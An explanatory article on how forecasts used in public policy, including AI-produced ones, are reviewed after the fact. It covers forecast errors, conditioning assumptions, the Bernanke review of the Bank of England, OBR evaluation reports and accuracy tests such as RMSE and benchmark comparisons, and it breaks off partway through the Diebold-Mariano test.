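# After-the-fact accountability for AI forecasts used in public policy

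## What does it mean to hold an AI forecast to account?

Governments and central banks routinely act on forecasts. A central bank sets interest rates based partly on expected inflation over the next year or two. A budget office estimates next year's tax receipts, a weather service warns a coast about an approaching storm, and a health department orders beds for a possible winter flu wave. For decades people made these forecasts with statistical or physical models they had built themselves, but AI systems increasingly produce all or part of them. "AI forecast" here means a forecast of this kind made by an AI system. The term does not cover forecasts of how fast AI itself will progress.

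Holding an AI forecast to account means asking, once the outcome is known, how far off the forecast was, why, and who should answer for it. Any such examination is an after-the-fact review. An audit is a stricter review in which someone other than the forecaster follows a set procedure.

### One inflation forecast, taken apart

For example, a central bank might forecast in February that inflation will be 2.5% in the last quarter of the year. If the statistics office publishes an official figure of 3.4% the following January, that figure is the outturn, the actual value of the quantity that was forecast. The forecast error is the outturn minus the forecast, here +0.9 percentage points, and the plus sign means that the forecast was too low. Some institutions subtract the outturn from the forecast instead, so the convention is worth checking before comparing two reviews. "Error" is a technical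 term and does not necessarily mean that anybody made a mistake.

The bank's staff took as given an oil price of $80 a barrel and an interest rate of 4%. Paths that a forecaster takes as given are called conditioning assumptions. The 2.5% forecast was therefore conditional on oil at $80 and interest rates at 4%. Suppose that oil went to $100 instead, and that by the bank's own rule of thumb a rise of that size adds 0.5 points to inflation. The oil price then accounts for 0.5 of the 0.9 points, leaving 0.4 to explain. Reviewers can also fairly ask whether $80 was a sensible assumption, but that question is separate from how well the model performed.

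Some of the remaining 0.4 may come from the data. In February, the latest official estimate was that the economy had grown by 0.2% in the previous quarter. By the summer, statisticians had fuller returns from businesses and raised the estimate to 0.6%, so the economy had been growing faster than anyone could tell in February. The data as they stood on a given date are called a data vintage, and a fair review judges the bank on the February vintage. The outturn can have vintages too. Statistics offices seldom revise consumer price indices by much, but they may revise GDP for years. Anyone reviewing a growth forecast therefore has to choose which vintage counts as the outturn, and that choice can determine whether the forecast is judged accurate.

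### The forecast, its use and the decision

People can also misuse a sound forecast after it is issued. Suppose the bank's staff forecast inflation of 2.5%, with a one-in-four chance of it exceeding 3%, but the briefing note for the rate-setters left out that chance. A finance ministry would make a similar mistake if it copied the 2.5% into a budget that assumes oil at $95, because the forecast applies only if oil is at $80.

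Suppose instead that the rate-setters saw the full range, understood it, and still left interest rates alone because they feared unemployment more than a year of inflation above 3%. The forecast and the way they used it were both fine. Their decision may have been wrong, or right but unlucky, but a better model would not have changed it. A newspaper would probably call all of these cases forecasting failures, but their remedies have little in common. For example, retraining a model would not fix a briefing process that strips out the uncertainty.

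Even when the forecast itself is being judged, a miss does not show that it was bad. Suppose the bank's method is sound, in the sense that its errors average zero, and that those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 0.8 points. The bank will still miss by 0.9 points or more about one year in four. A worse model, with the same spread of errors but forecasts that run a full point too low on average, will land within a quarter of a point of the actual figure about one year in nine, compared with one year in four for the sound model. A near-perfect hit is therefore only about twice as likely to come from the sound model as from the worse one, which makes it weak evidence for deciding whom to promote.

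A forecast can also be accurate because two mistakes cancel out. If the bank's staff had overestimated wage pressure by enough to add half a point to the forecast, that mistake would have exactly offset the effect of the oil price and made the forecast look better. Judging a forecast by how things turned out rather than by what the forecaster could have known is called outcome bias, and a review that only subtracts the forecast from the outcome encourages this bias.

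### What accountability adds to accuracy

Accountability for an AI forecast is a relationship between people in which one has a duty to explain the forecast, including why it was wrong, and another is entitled to ask for that explanation and keep asking if it is inadequate. The answer has consequences, which may include a corrected method, a retired model, a tighter mandate or, in the extreme, a lost job. A record of forecast errors is necessary to measure accuracy, but keeping one is not enough for accountability because nobody has to read it or reply to it.

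Central banks are a clear case because elected politicians have deliberately given up day-to-day control over them. In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, an essay for the blog of the European Consortium for Political Research, Mustacchi (2026) notes that the European Central Bank (ECB) describes accountability as the necessary counterpart of its independence. The ECB must explain its policies to citizens and their elected representatives, mainly through the European Parliament. Some institutions, including the Bank of England and the UK's budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, go further and publish regular reviews of their own errors.

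Accuracy and accountability do not always go together. A public body might rely on a model that has an excellent record but that nobody on its staff understands, and it will struggle to explain what happened the first time the model fails badly. Another might forecast rather poorly but publish a full account each year of where its errors came from, so that outsiders can decide how far to trust its forecasts.

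An AI system cannot itself be held to account. As Mustacchi observes, an algorithm cannot defend a decision in public or assume responsibility for an error. "Holding an AI forecast to account" is therefore shorthand for holding to account the people who built the system, chose it, ran it or relied on its output. When a public body buys its forecasts from a company, some of these people may not work for the public.

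### What kinds of AI system make forecasts?

How much those people can explain depends a good deal on the type of system. Machine-learning models trained on numerical data are the most similar to older statistical methods. Their builders feed in past figures on, say, energy use, card payments and job advertisements, along with the GDP growth that followed, and an algorithm finds the combination of inputs that would have predicted growth best. The Czech National Bank has a model of this type that forecasts quarterly GDP from weekly data. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that it is about as accurate as the bank's own economists. If the bank has kept the model and its inputs, a reviewer can change one input and see how the forecast changes. Explaining that change in economic terms is harder, since a model may combine hundreds of inputs in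 ways that match no textbook account of the economy.

Large language models work differently. They are trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, and an official can ask one for next year's inflation rate or the probability that inflation will exceed 3%. Central banks have an obvious interest in the technology because they use and produce a lot of text, as *Data science in central banking* (2026) notes. It was published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), through which central banks cooperate. The model usually gives a paragraph of reasoning with its number, but that paragraph is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the number, so it may not provide the explanation that accountability requires. Wording the question differently can also change the answer, so the exact question is part of the forecast.

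AI models of physical systems are a third family, and the best known are weather models. A conventional weather model computes the next state of the atmosphere from the equations of physics. An AI weather model instead learns from decades of reconstructed past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. Repeating this step produces a forecast for several days. Weather forecasts are much easier to review than forecasts of quarterly GDP, because weather outturns arrive every day from thousands of places, while GDP has only four outturns a year, which the statistics office may revise.

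The distinction between AI forecasts and conventional ones is already becoming less clear. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) presents plain-text workflow files, standard model specifications and reference material that an off-the-shelf AI coding agent uses to carry out econometric analysis for central bankers. A forecast produced this way could come from a conventional equation. The AI system's contribution would be in the choice of equation and in the code, and a reviewer who looked only at the equation would miss it.

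### How widely do central banks use AI?

Nearly every survey shows AI use growing, though mostly outside forecasting. *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), a BIS report of 28 October 2026, describes significant interest in AI among central banks because it could support many of their activities. *Banki centralne stawiają na AI. Cyberbezpieczeństwo przed polityką pieniężną* (CEO Magazyn Polska, 2026), a Polish business magazine's article on the BIS's findings from the same day, reports that central banks expect AI to have the largest impact in cybersecurity and much less in monetary policy.

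The report belongs to a series from the Irving Fisher Committee, a central bank statistics group hosted by the BIS. The previous report, *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), drew on a 2024 survey. The BIS noted that central banks were by then experimenting with generative AI to find information, write code and analyse data, but that many were still at an early stage of adoption.

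More recently, economics departments rated the impact of AI on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024, according to the trade publication Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026). Bank supervisors took up AI faster. The share of supervisory authorities using it for supervision rose from 24.2% in 2025 to about three quarters of the 35 that gave data a year later, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026). They most often used it to summarise documents, not to forecast. Managers of foreign reserves have been slower to adopt AI. In late 2025 the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, published a survey of 10 central banks with combined assets of roughly $6.5 trillion. NDTV reported that AI was not a core part of operations at most of them, and that the banks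 that had gone furthest with it were the most cautious about the risks.

Adoption figures like these overstate how much AI is used for forecasting, but some central banks do use it. Mustacchi notes that the ECB uses machine learning to forecast inflation and to assess inflation risks in real time. In June 2024, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Bank for International Settlements* that the Bank of England had adopted AI to predict economic growth, bank distress and financial crises, while the US Federal Reserve was not considering AI for any policy work.

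### Is it enough that officials take the decision?

Mustacchi argues that AI affects accountability even though no AI system sets an interest rate in any of these cases. "AI does not need to make a decision to influence one," she writes. The usual distinction between supporting a decision and making one is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system that produces forecasts, simulates scenarios or flags risks affects which trends officials consider in the first place. The more it does so, the more it shapes their reasoning, even if humans cast every vote on the committee.

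She argues that the usual remedy, a "human in the loop", provides meaningful oversight only if the people involved can understand the output, question it and, when necessary, reject it. Approving a final recommendation does not meet that standard. If a rate decision depends in part on a system that nobody can reconstruct, responsibility spreads thinly across models, technical teams and policymakers. It may then be very hard to find out who was responsible in practice, even if formal responsibility is clear on paper.

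Mustacchi concludes that accountability has to start before the decision. Where AI plays a material part in an analysis, she wants the central bank to be able to trace what the system produced, who checked it, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. She does not ask central banks to publish every model. She thinks independence makes traceability more pressing, because a body with wide discretion owes more explanation than one that takes orders. She argues from how institutions work rather than from a documented case of a central bank losing track of its own reasoning, so she identifies a risk without showing how common the problem is.

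Many central bankers would say that existing arrangements already provide this accountability. The BIS predicted in 2024 that policymakers would remain responsible for interest rate decisions even if central banks adopted AI widely, according to The Asia Business Daily. NDTV quoted one participant in the reserve managers' survey as saying, "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people." There is a reasonable case for this position. Central banks have always relied on models, some with hundreds of equations, and on the hunches of senior economists, which no one can rerun either. A committee that adopts a forecast is responsible for it, whatever its source. Special rules for AI might weaken that principle by letting officials blame the AI.

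On this view, central banks should fit AI into the risk management they already have. *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, a summary of BIS proposals along these lines, lists ten actions, including keeping an inventory of AI tools, monitoring regularly and reporting incidents. An institution that took all ten would do part of what Mustacchi asks for, so the two camps differ less in practice than their rhetoric suggests.

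People still disagree about whether clear formal responsibility is enough to produce an explanation. In the example of the invented central bank, a parliamentary committee might ask the governor why inflation came in 0.9 points above the forecast. The governor can easily accept responsibility, whether or not the bank used an AI system. But the staff can work out how much of the miss came from oil, revised data and the model only if they still have the February data, the assumptions and a working copy of the forecaster. With a conventional model in the bank's own files, they can probably give the committee its answer within days. If the forecast came from a language model that the supplier has since replaced, and nobody wrote down the question it was given, the governor is still responsible but can't explain the miss to the committee.

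## How do central banks and budget offices review their own forecasts?

Central banks and budget offices were reviewing their failed forecasts long before AI systems produced any of them. Some reviews are one-off inquiries by an outsider, and others are annual reports by the forecasters' own staff. The arrangements differ in who can start a review, what the reviewer may examine, how much is published and whether anyone has to make changes afterwards. British institutions are a good starting point because they have tried both approaches and published a great deal about them.

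### The Bank of England's earlier reviews

The Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, aiming to keep inflation at 2%. Four times a year it publishes forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment for the next three years. In 2012 David Stockton, a former research director at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the committee's forecasting. The Bank later set up an Independent Evaluation Office, which Central Banking describes in *Bernanke to lead BoE review of inflation forecasting* as an autonomous unit within the Bank. In November 2015 that office published its own evaluation of the Bank's forecasts.

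The Bank rejected Stockton's suggestion that MPC members vote on the forecast. He also recommended publishing alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast. The Bank did so in February 2015, for lower oil prices, and in May 2015, for faster growth in the labour supply, but not regularly. Stockton also warned that the forecasters tended to make small changes to the previous forecast instead of asking whether it still made sense. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, found the same habit twelve years later.

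The Bank's staff also analysed forecast misses internally. Bernanke (2024) notes in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that their reports from 2015 were more detailed and quantitative than the summaries the Bank published. The Bank releases transcripts of MPC meetings and the accompanying staff material only after eight years, so outsiders first saw these reports in 2024. By then the reports were too old to help anyone question the committee about its current forecasts.

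### How Bernanke carried out his review

Inflation rose far above target in 2021 and 2022, and the Bank of England drew heavy criticism. In May 2023 the Court of Directors, the Bank's governing board, decided to commission a review of forecasting in times of high uncertainty. The governor and deputy governors sit on the Court alongside non-executive members. In July the Bank announced that Ben Bernanke would lead the review, with support from the Independent Evaluation Office.

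Bernanke and his colleagues held about 60 interviews with individuals and small groups. They spoke to every serving MPC member, some former members and senior staff, as well as journalists, investors, academics, trade union economists and rival forecasters outside the Bank. He and a research assistant spent three weeks at the Bank before the interest rate decision of 2 November 2023. Both watched staff and committee members prepare the forecast, and Bernanke had special permission to attend the meetings where the committee made its decision. He could therefore see how staff made the forecast and how the committee used it, which published errors alone would not have shown.

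The Independent Evaluation Office led case studies of past forecasts. The team also compared the Bank's procedures and accuracy with those of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. It then compared the Bank with private forecasters, who predict the same British statistics at roughly the same time. Bernanke concluded that the Bank had done about as well as others in a period of very large shocks, and he mostly criticized its equipment and working habits.

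### What he found wrong

Some of the Bank's main forecasting software was out of date. Its database held several million series, but finding and extracting one or charting it often took extra programs and several steps. Staff frequently had to move results between models by hand, and they did not adequately update, test or re-estimate many of the models. Bernanke attributed this to the work of producing each quarter's forecast, which left staff little time for maintenance, rather than to a lack of effort.

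The central model in the system was COMPASS, which derives the behaviour of the whole economy from assumptions about how households and firms make choices. It uses 18 observed data series. COMPASS lacks a detailed account of banks or energy, and its forecasts tend to show the economy returning to normal too quickly. It also assumes that people's long-run inflation expectations stay at 2%, which pulls its inflation forecasts back towards the target. This is a drawback for users who need to know whether inflation might stay high.

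By the time Bernanke arrived, staff no longer used COMPASS to estimate how interest rates affect the economy. They used it mainly to combine other models' output with human judgement and to check that the accounts added up. Each round started from the previous forecast, and members' judgements generally accumulated. For example, members had come to believe that high inflation was feeding into wages more strongly than the models implied, so they raised the forecasts for both. Staff kept records of such adjustments, but the system made it hard to work out afterwards how much each had contributed to a forecast error.

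Staff turnover also makes forecasts harder to review. Respondents to the review's survey in the relevant teams had been in their current roles for about three years on average, and the Bank forecasts three years ahead. Many of those who worked on a three-year forecast will therefore have changed jobs before the outcome is known, so its reviewers will depend on written records and working models.

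### Recommendations 5 and 7

Two of Bernanke's twelve recommendations deal most directly with learning from errors. Recommendation 5 would make staff responsible for identifying significant errors and tracing their sources, with a focus on errors that did not come from surprises in the standard conditioning assumptions. Staff would regularly evaluate the models that contributed to these errors and examine any variable for which human judgement kept overriding the models, since a constant need for adjustment may mean the model is wrong. They would then meet routinely with MPC members to discuss whether to change a model or an important assumption outright.

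Bernanke suggested that this analysis could also test for groupthink. If most errors come from unpredictable changes in factors such as world energy prices, groupthink is probably not the problem. If they come from faults the Bank keeps failing to correct, it may need to listen more to people who disagree with it. The test isn't conclusive, because a committee can overlook a risk together even when the eventual shock was hard to predict.

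Robert Wood, who used to work on the Bank's forecasting team, doubted that Recommendation 5 would work. In an essay in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection edited by Aikman and Barwell, he thought MPC members would lack the time, and he could not see how nine people would agree on why a forecast had failed unless they shared a theory of the economy.

In Recommendation 7, Bernanke asked for regular alternative scenarios, which are extra forecasts that change a few assumptions and keep the rest. They could compare interest rate policies, show the effects of a risk such as an energy shock, or show what would follow if the committee were wrong about how the economy works. He also wanted to use them on old forecasts, to work out how much of a past error came from conditioning assumptions, judgements and other causes.

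For that last use, staff do a counterfactual rerun, in which they run the original forecast again with the actual paths of energy prices, interest rates and other inputs in place of the assumed ones. This isolates the part of the error that came from the assumptions. The oil-price rule of thumb did the same for the invented central bank, but a rerun uses the full model. Staff can also test a particular judgement by rerunning the forecast without it and seeing what changes.

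The Bank of England's unemployment forecast of February 2021 assumed, by convention, that the government would do only what it had already announced. The forecast therefore assumed that the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people whose work had stopped in the pandemic, would end as scheduled. Almost everyone expected the government to extend the scheme, and it soon did. Unemployment came in lower than forecast, and part of the error came from an assumption that few people at the Bank are likely to have believed. Somebody who compared only the forecast and the outcome might have blamed the Bank's model of the labour market.

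Bernanke also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which surround each forecast with bands showing how likely different outcomes are. He found that the committee's adjustments to the bands had little basis in data. But Aikman points out in his own essay that the charts let outsiders check, over a long period, whether outcomes fell within each band as often as the Bank had predicted. It is much less clear how to hold a committee accountable for the scenarios it chooses, especially if it attaches no probabilities to them.

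### What the Bank did next

The Bank of England (2024) responded on the day the review came out, promising action on all twelve recommendations. Its plans included a modern system for evaluating forecast errors and a process to ensure the results led to better models. It would report progress to the Court, which had commissioned the review, and give the public an update by the end of the year.

In Aikman and Barwell's collection, Chris Giles of the Financial Times called Recommendation 5 extraordinary because he thought Bernanke expected the Bank to analyse its errors behind closed doors. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) already did this in public. Giles had found a real gap, since Recommendation 5 does not require the Bank to publish anything. But he was somewhat harsh on Bernanke, who had praised the Bank's published discussions of its misses and, in Recommendation 11, suggested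 adding an analysis of recent errors and any corrective steps.

The Bank of England largely closed this gap on 23 January 2026, when it published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* (Bank of England, 2026). Bank staff wrote the report, and the chief economist, Huw Pill, wrote a foreword. It covers forecasts of inflation, GDP growth, wage growth and unemployment made from February 2015 to August 2025. One part applies statistical tests to the whole period, and another examines the large misses since mid-2021. Earlier evaluations had generally done one or the other. The Bank plans further reports, which may cover other variables.

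Staff gave rival models only the data available at the time of each Bank forecast, and they usually compared forecasts with the official figures as they stood three years later. To measure the effect of a wrong conditioning assumption, they replaced the assumed path with the actual one and reran the models the Bank had used for the forecast. They could do this only because the Bank could still run those models.

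The Bank also published a technical paper, the evaluation code and the underlying data, and invited comments. The code is a Python package that runs the report's main statistical tests. An outside economist can therefore check the Bank's calculations or add a rival model. The reruns of past forecasts are harder for outsiders to check because they depend on the Bank's own forecasting models.

The report in part explains lessons that the Bank had already acted on. Before the report, staff had improved how COMPASS handles energy prices and adjusted the models used for policy analysis so that interest rates affect the economy sooner. They were also checking the economy's productive capacity more often. Work on wages, and on how wages and prices affect each other, is still to come. A later report will be a better test of the process, because readers will be able to see whether the Bank followed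 up weaknesses it had identified in public.

The forecast used to represent the MPC's "best collective judgement", a phrase that nobody had defined precisely but that suggested broad agreement. Staff now propose a forecast, which a majority of the committee must agree is a reasonable baseline, and the MPC considers it alongside scenarios and risk assessments. This arrangement makes disagreement among the nine members more visible, but it also makes responsibility less clear, because a member questioned about a large error can reply that the forecast was only a reasonable baseline. Nearly all the forecasts in the 2026 report predate this arrangement, so the report provides little evidence of how well it works.

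### Other ways to involve outsiders

Bernanke's appointment was for a single review. The Czech National Bank also used external reviewers in 2024. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), by contrast, has a permanent Independent Evaluation Office. The office works separately from IMF management and reports to the Executive Board, through which member countries oversee the institution. In 2014 the office published an evaluation of the IMF's forecasts that covered their accuracy, how staff produced them, and what member countries thought of them.

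A permanent office can choose to investigate without waiting for a crisis, and it can check later what happened to its advice. A one-off reviewer with Bernanke's reputation attracts more attention, but the institution decides whether to invite a reviewer and sets the terms. As a middle option for Britain, Wood proposed that Parliament's Treasury Committee commission a review of the Bank's modelling and communications every five years or so, with the same access to staff that Bernanke had.

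### The budget office's yearly duty

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's official economic and budget forecasts since its creation in 2010. By law it must assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, which it does in an annual evaluation report. The committee that leads the OBR signs the report, and the Treasury receives a final copy two working days before publication.

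The *Forecast evaluation report* of June 2026 (Office for Budget Responsibility, 2026) examines forecasts of the 2024-25 financial year made about one, two and five years ahead. Spreadsheets published with it contain more detailed comparisons and databases on the condition and development of the OBR's models. The report also lists planned improvements, including work on business investment, trade, corporation tax and income tax paid through self-assessment. The OBR has already changed its assumption about how energy prices feed through to wider inflation.

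For the five-year comparison, the OBR used the central scenario it published in July 2020 instead of its official March forecast, which it had finished before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. It explained the choice, and there is a good case for it, because the March forecast would mostly have shown that the OBR had not foreseen Covid. But the OBR still chose which of its own projections to assess, and a formal audit should have a procedure that specifies this in advance.

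The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) calls the gap between forecast and outturn a "difference", where most economists would call it a forecast error. Many differences come from shocks or from government policy changes made after the forecast was finished. Others come from weaknesses that better models, data or assumptions could have reduced. The OBR reserves "genuine errors" for mistakes that it would have corrected before publication if it had noticed them. Counting the same tax twice in a spreadsheet would qualify, but using a reasonable equation that turned out to underpredict wages would not.

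The OBR's distinction between genuine errors and "differences" helps in deciding how to respond to a miss, since a genuine error calls for better checking and a weak equation calls for more research. The same distinction would apply to an AI system. If a program accidentally fed last year's figures into the system, that would be a genuine error even if the forecast happened to be right. However, "difference" can make an avoidable modelling failure sound harmless, so readers need to look at the explanation behind the label.

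### Testing one disputed assumption repeatedly

The OBR's record on fiscal multipliers shows how regular evaluation can deal with a specific criticism. Broadly, a fiscal multiplier measures how much a change in taxes or public spending affects the size of the economy. The OBR uses a narrower definition than many economists do, covering only the effect on demand. It estimates separately how policy affects the economy's capacity to produce. Some disagreements about its numbers may therefore come from comparing multipliers that measure different things.

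The OBR publishes the multipliers it starts from, and then adjusts them for the circumstances:

| Type of measure | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Welfare and other annually managed spending | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Departments' day-to-day spending | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
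| Departments' capital spending | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On these figures, an extra £10 billion a year of capital spending adds £10 billion to GDP in the first year, £8.3 billion in the second and nothing by the sixth. The effect fades because government projects compete with private firms for workers and other resources. Higher wages and interest rates then lead firms to produce less than they otherwise would.

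After the government announced large spending cuts in 2010, some analysts argued that the OBR's multipliers were too low, which would mean it had underestimated how much the cuts would hurt growth. The OBR examined this in several evaluation reports between 2012 and 2017 and found limited evidence that the multipliers had been too low or had faded too quickly, but it acknowledged that any estimate was very uncertain.

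After the October 2024 budget, critics again said that the OBR's multipliers were too low and faded too fast, this time for a spending increase. The government planned to raise spending by £60 billion and taxes by £25 billion in 2025-26, adding £35 billion to borrowing. Because the economy had little spare capacity, the OBR assumed a smaller boost than its standard multipliers implied. It estimated that the package would add about 0.6% to demand that year.

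The OBR forecast growth of 2% in 2025, but the latest official estimate is 1.4%. If the budget had stimulated the economy more than the OBR expected, growth should have been higher than forecast, other things being equal. Instead, it fell short by about as much as the whole estimated boost to demand. The OBR concludes that its multipliers were probably not too low, at least for the first year.

The result is evidence against the critics, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without the budget. The critics could still be right if other forces took more than 0.6 points off growth and hid a larger boost from the budget. The OBR mentions several possible forces, including US trade policy, higher energy prices and a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. One year of data also can't show whether the OBR's multipliers fade too quickly, and the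 OBR plans to return to that question as more years of data come in.

Even so, the procedure has advantages. The OBR published its assumptions before the outcome was known, so critics could object to a specific number and return to it later. A public body using an AI forecaster may not be able to publish an equivalent number, because the system may not contain a single parameter for the effect of government spending. The body could still give critics something to test by publishing the system's forecasts with and without a given policy.

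### A European duty to act on bias

The EU's directive on national budgetary frameworks, Directive 2011/85/EU, requires member states to have the economic and budget forecasts behind their fiscal plans evaluated regularly, including after the fact. They must publish the results and take them into account in later forecasts. If an evaluation finds a significant bias in the economic forecasts over at least four consecutive years, the government must take the necessary action and make it public. The EU amended the directive in 2024 as part of a wider reform of its fiscal rules.

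A fixed trigger makes it harder for a finance ministry to publish the same optimistic forecast every year with a new explanation. But a ministry could do a lot of damage to its budget in the four years before the duty applies, and it can dispute which biases are significant and what action is necessary. The rule is useful for AI forecasts because it covers the country's forecasts, whichever model produced them. On a plain reading, a ministry that replaces its AI system every year does not restart the four-year count.

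### What the reviews share, and what Bernanke could not review

Although the British reviews differ, the reviewers all separate conditioning assumptions from the rest of the forecast, compare the results with what others predicted, and account for later revisions to the data. They also try to explain a miss before deciding whether anyone was at fault.

Richard Davies of the London School of Economics proposes a way to make such comparisons easier. In an essay for Aikman and Barwell, he suggests that the Bank, the OBR and others privately share an additional forecast. Each would run its own model on the same data, over the same period and with as little human judgement as possible, so that differences between the forecasts would come mainly from the models. Davies expects this to become more important as AI makes models less transparent.

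None of these comparisons shows whether officials made good decisions with the forecasts they had. The Court told Bernanke to look forward and not to conduct an "ex-post review of policy decisions", although he could draw lessons from the past. In *The Bernanke Review*, the investment research firm Exante Data pointed out this restriction and thought the review looked like an attempt to deflect criticism. *Outmoded Bank of England boss Bailey given a lifeline* (2024), a column in The National, complained that Bernanke had not said what he thought of the governor, Andrew Bailey, and the rest of the MPC. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, argued in *Bernanke Review exposes Bank of England's failings* that the real problem was a lack of diverse thinking on the committee, and feared that the Bank would repeat its mistakes "in a more sophisticated way".

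Sushil Wadhwani, a former MPC member, thought Bernanke had been too lenient with the Bank in observing that other central banks did just as badly. Several economists had warned of higher inflation as early as November 2020, some of them because the money supply was growing very fast. Wadhwani doubted that the Bank would have paid more attention to that evidence even if it had already adopted all of Bernanke's recommendations. Another economist, whom Aikman and Barwell quote anonymously, argued that the committee's judgements about the economy would have driven its decisions regardless of how it presented the forecast.

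The narrower remit is reasonable because serving MPC members may speak more freely to a reviewer who is not grading their votes. Bernanke's criticisms of the software and models were also useful, whatever one's view of the committee. He did consider policy to some extent. He compared the timing of interest rate rises, though only as an illustration, and found that, with hindsight, all the central banks had been slow but the Bank of England had moved earlier than most.

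The harder problem is that the forecast may not be separate from the interest rate decision. Bernanke reports that several people he spoke to asked whether the forecast was an input to the decision or was produced jointly with it, as much to justify the decision as to inform it. To the extent that they were produced jointly, the committee's preferred interest rate may have influenced the forecast. A reviewer who is not allowed to review the decision would then struggle to explain why the forecast was wrong.

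## What can a long record of forecasts show about a model?

A sound model and a biased one can both miss by 0.9 points, so a reviewer can seldom distinguish them using a single outturn. With forty outturns, the reviewer can measure how large the errors usually are and whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The reviewer can also check efficiency, meaning whether information available when the forecasts were made could have predicted the errors.

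Most of the tests are decades old and need only the forecasts, their dates and the outcomes. A reviewer can therefore run them on a language model's forecasts as easily as on those of a committee of economists, without understanding how either reached its numbers. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the versions the Bank of England uses. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Methodology* is a shorter guide to the same tests for users of its software.

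### How large is a typical error?

The usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE). For N forecast errors e₁ to e_N:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) ÷ N]

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of +1, −1 and +4 points give an RMSE of about 2.4, while the average of their sizes is 2. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, which is appropriate if one miss of four points does more harm than four misses of one point.

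The Bank of England's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts had a root mean square error of 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. Wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600% over 2021 and 2022, and nobody's inflation forecasts did well, so the larger error doesn't by itself show that the Bank's forecasting got worse.

### Why compare with a benchmark?

A benchmark forecast helps separate skill from luck because every forecaster faces the same shocks. If a war doubles everyone's errors, the ratio between two forecasters' root-mean-square errors stays the same. The comparison is fair only if the benchmark uses the data as they stood when the forecaster made the forecast, without later revisions.

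The simplest benchmark is a random walk, which predicts that the latest known value will continue. An autoregression predicts a variable from its own recent values. A Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) predicts many variables, here the 20 used in COMPASS, from one another's past values, and constrains its many coefficients so that they do not fit noise. Bank staff also ran COMPASS without human judgement, and compared the Bank's forecasts with the average forecast from a survey of outside forecasters.

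The table gives each rival's RMSE divided by the Bank's for 2015–25. A ratio above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. A dash marks a comparison the Bank did not report.

| Variable | Horizon | Autoregression | BVAR | Mechanical COMPASS | Outside forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Current quarter | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.1 | – |
| | 1 year ahead | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| | 2 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
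| | 3 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth | Current quarter | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | – |
| | 1 year ahead | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| | 2 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | 3 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | Current quarter | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | – |
| | 1 year ahead | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | – |
| | 2 years ahead | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |
| | 3 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |
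| Unemployment | Current quarter | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| | 1 year ahead | 0.8 | – | – | 1.1 |
| | 2 years ahead | 1.2 | – | – | 1.2 |
| | 3 years ahead | 1.3 | – | – | 1.2 |

The Bank's forecasts beat those of mechanical models by the most in the current quarter, when staff have monthly data and surveys that the models lack. Two and three years ahead, its inflation and growth forecasts were about as accurate as those from a simple autoregression. That is a modest result for such a large operation, since interest rates take a year or more to have much of their effect. But the Bank also needs to explain its forecasts and estimate what a different interest rate would do, and it can't use an autoregression for either.

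COMPASS's small lead on inflation probably overstates its forecasting ability. Staff estimated the model on the data available at each date, but they used the 2025 version, whose builders had improved its treatment of energy after the inflation surge.

The Bank did worst on current-quarter unemployment, where the autoregression's typical error was less than a third of the Bank's. The furlough assumption explains part of this gap, but the Bank also made fairly large errors at other times.

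Benchmarks can also change which forecasts look weakest. In *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, Kanngiesser and Willems (2024) found that the Bank's forecasts since November 2011 were less accurate for inflation than for growth, unemployment or real wages, after adjusting for how much each variable normally moves. But neither a random walk nor an autoregression beat the Bank's inflation forecasts at any reported horizon, while an autoregression beat its real wage forecasts two and three years ahead. Inflation was evidently harder to predict, and the wage forecasts had more obvious room for improvement.

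### Is a lead larger than chance would produce?

A forecaster can lead a rival by luck, especially over a short record. The Diebold-Mariano test measures whether the lead is too large for that to be a good explanation. For each date, the reviewer subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's to get a difference d, and then calculates:

DM = average of d ÷ standard error of that average

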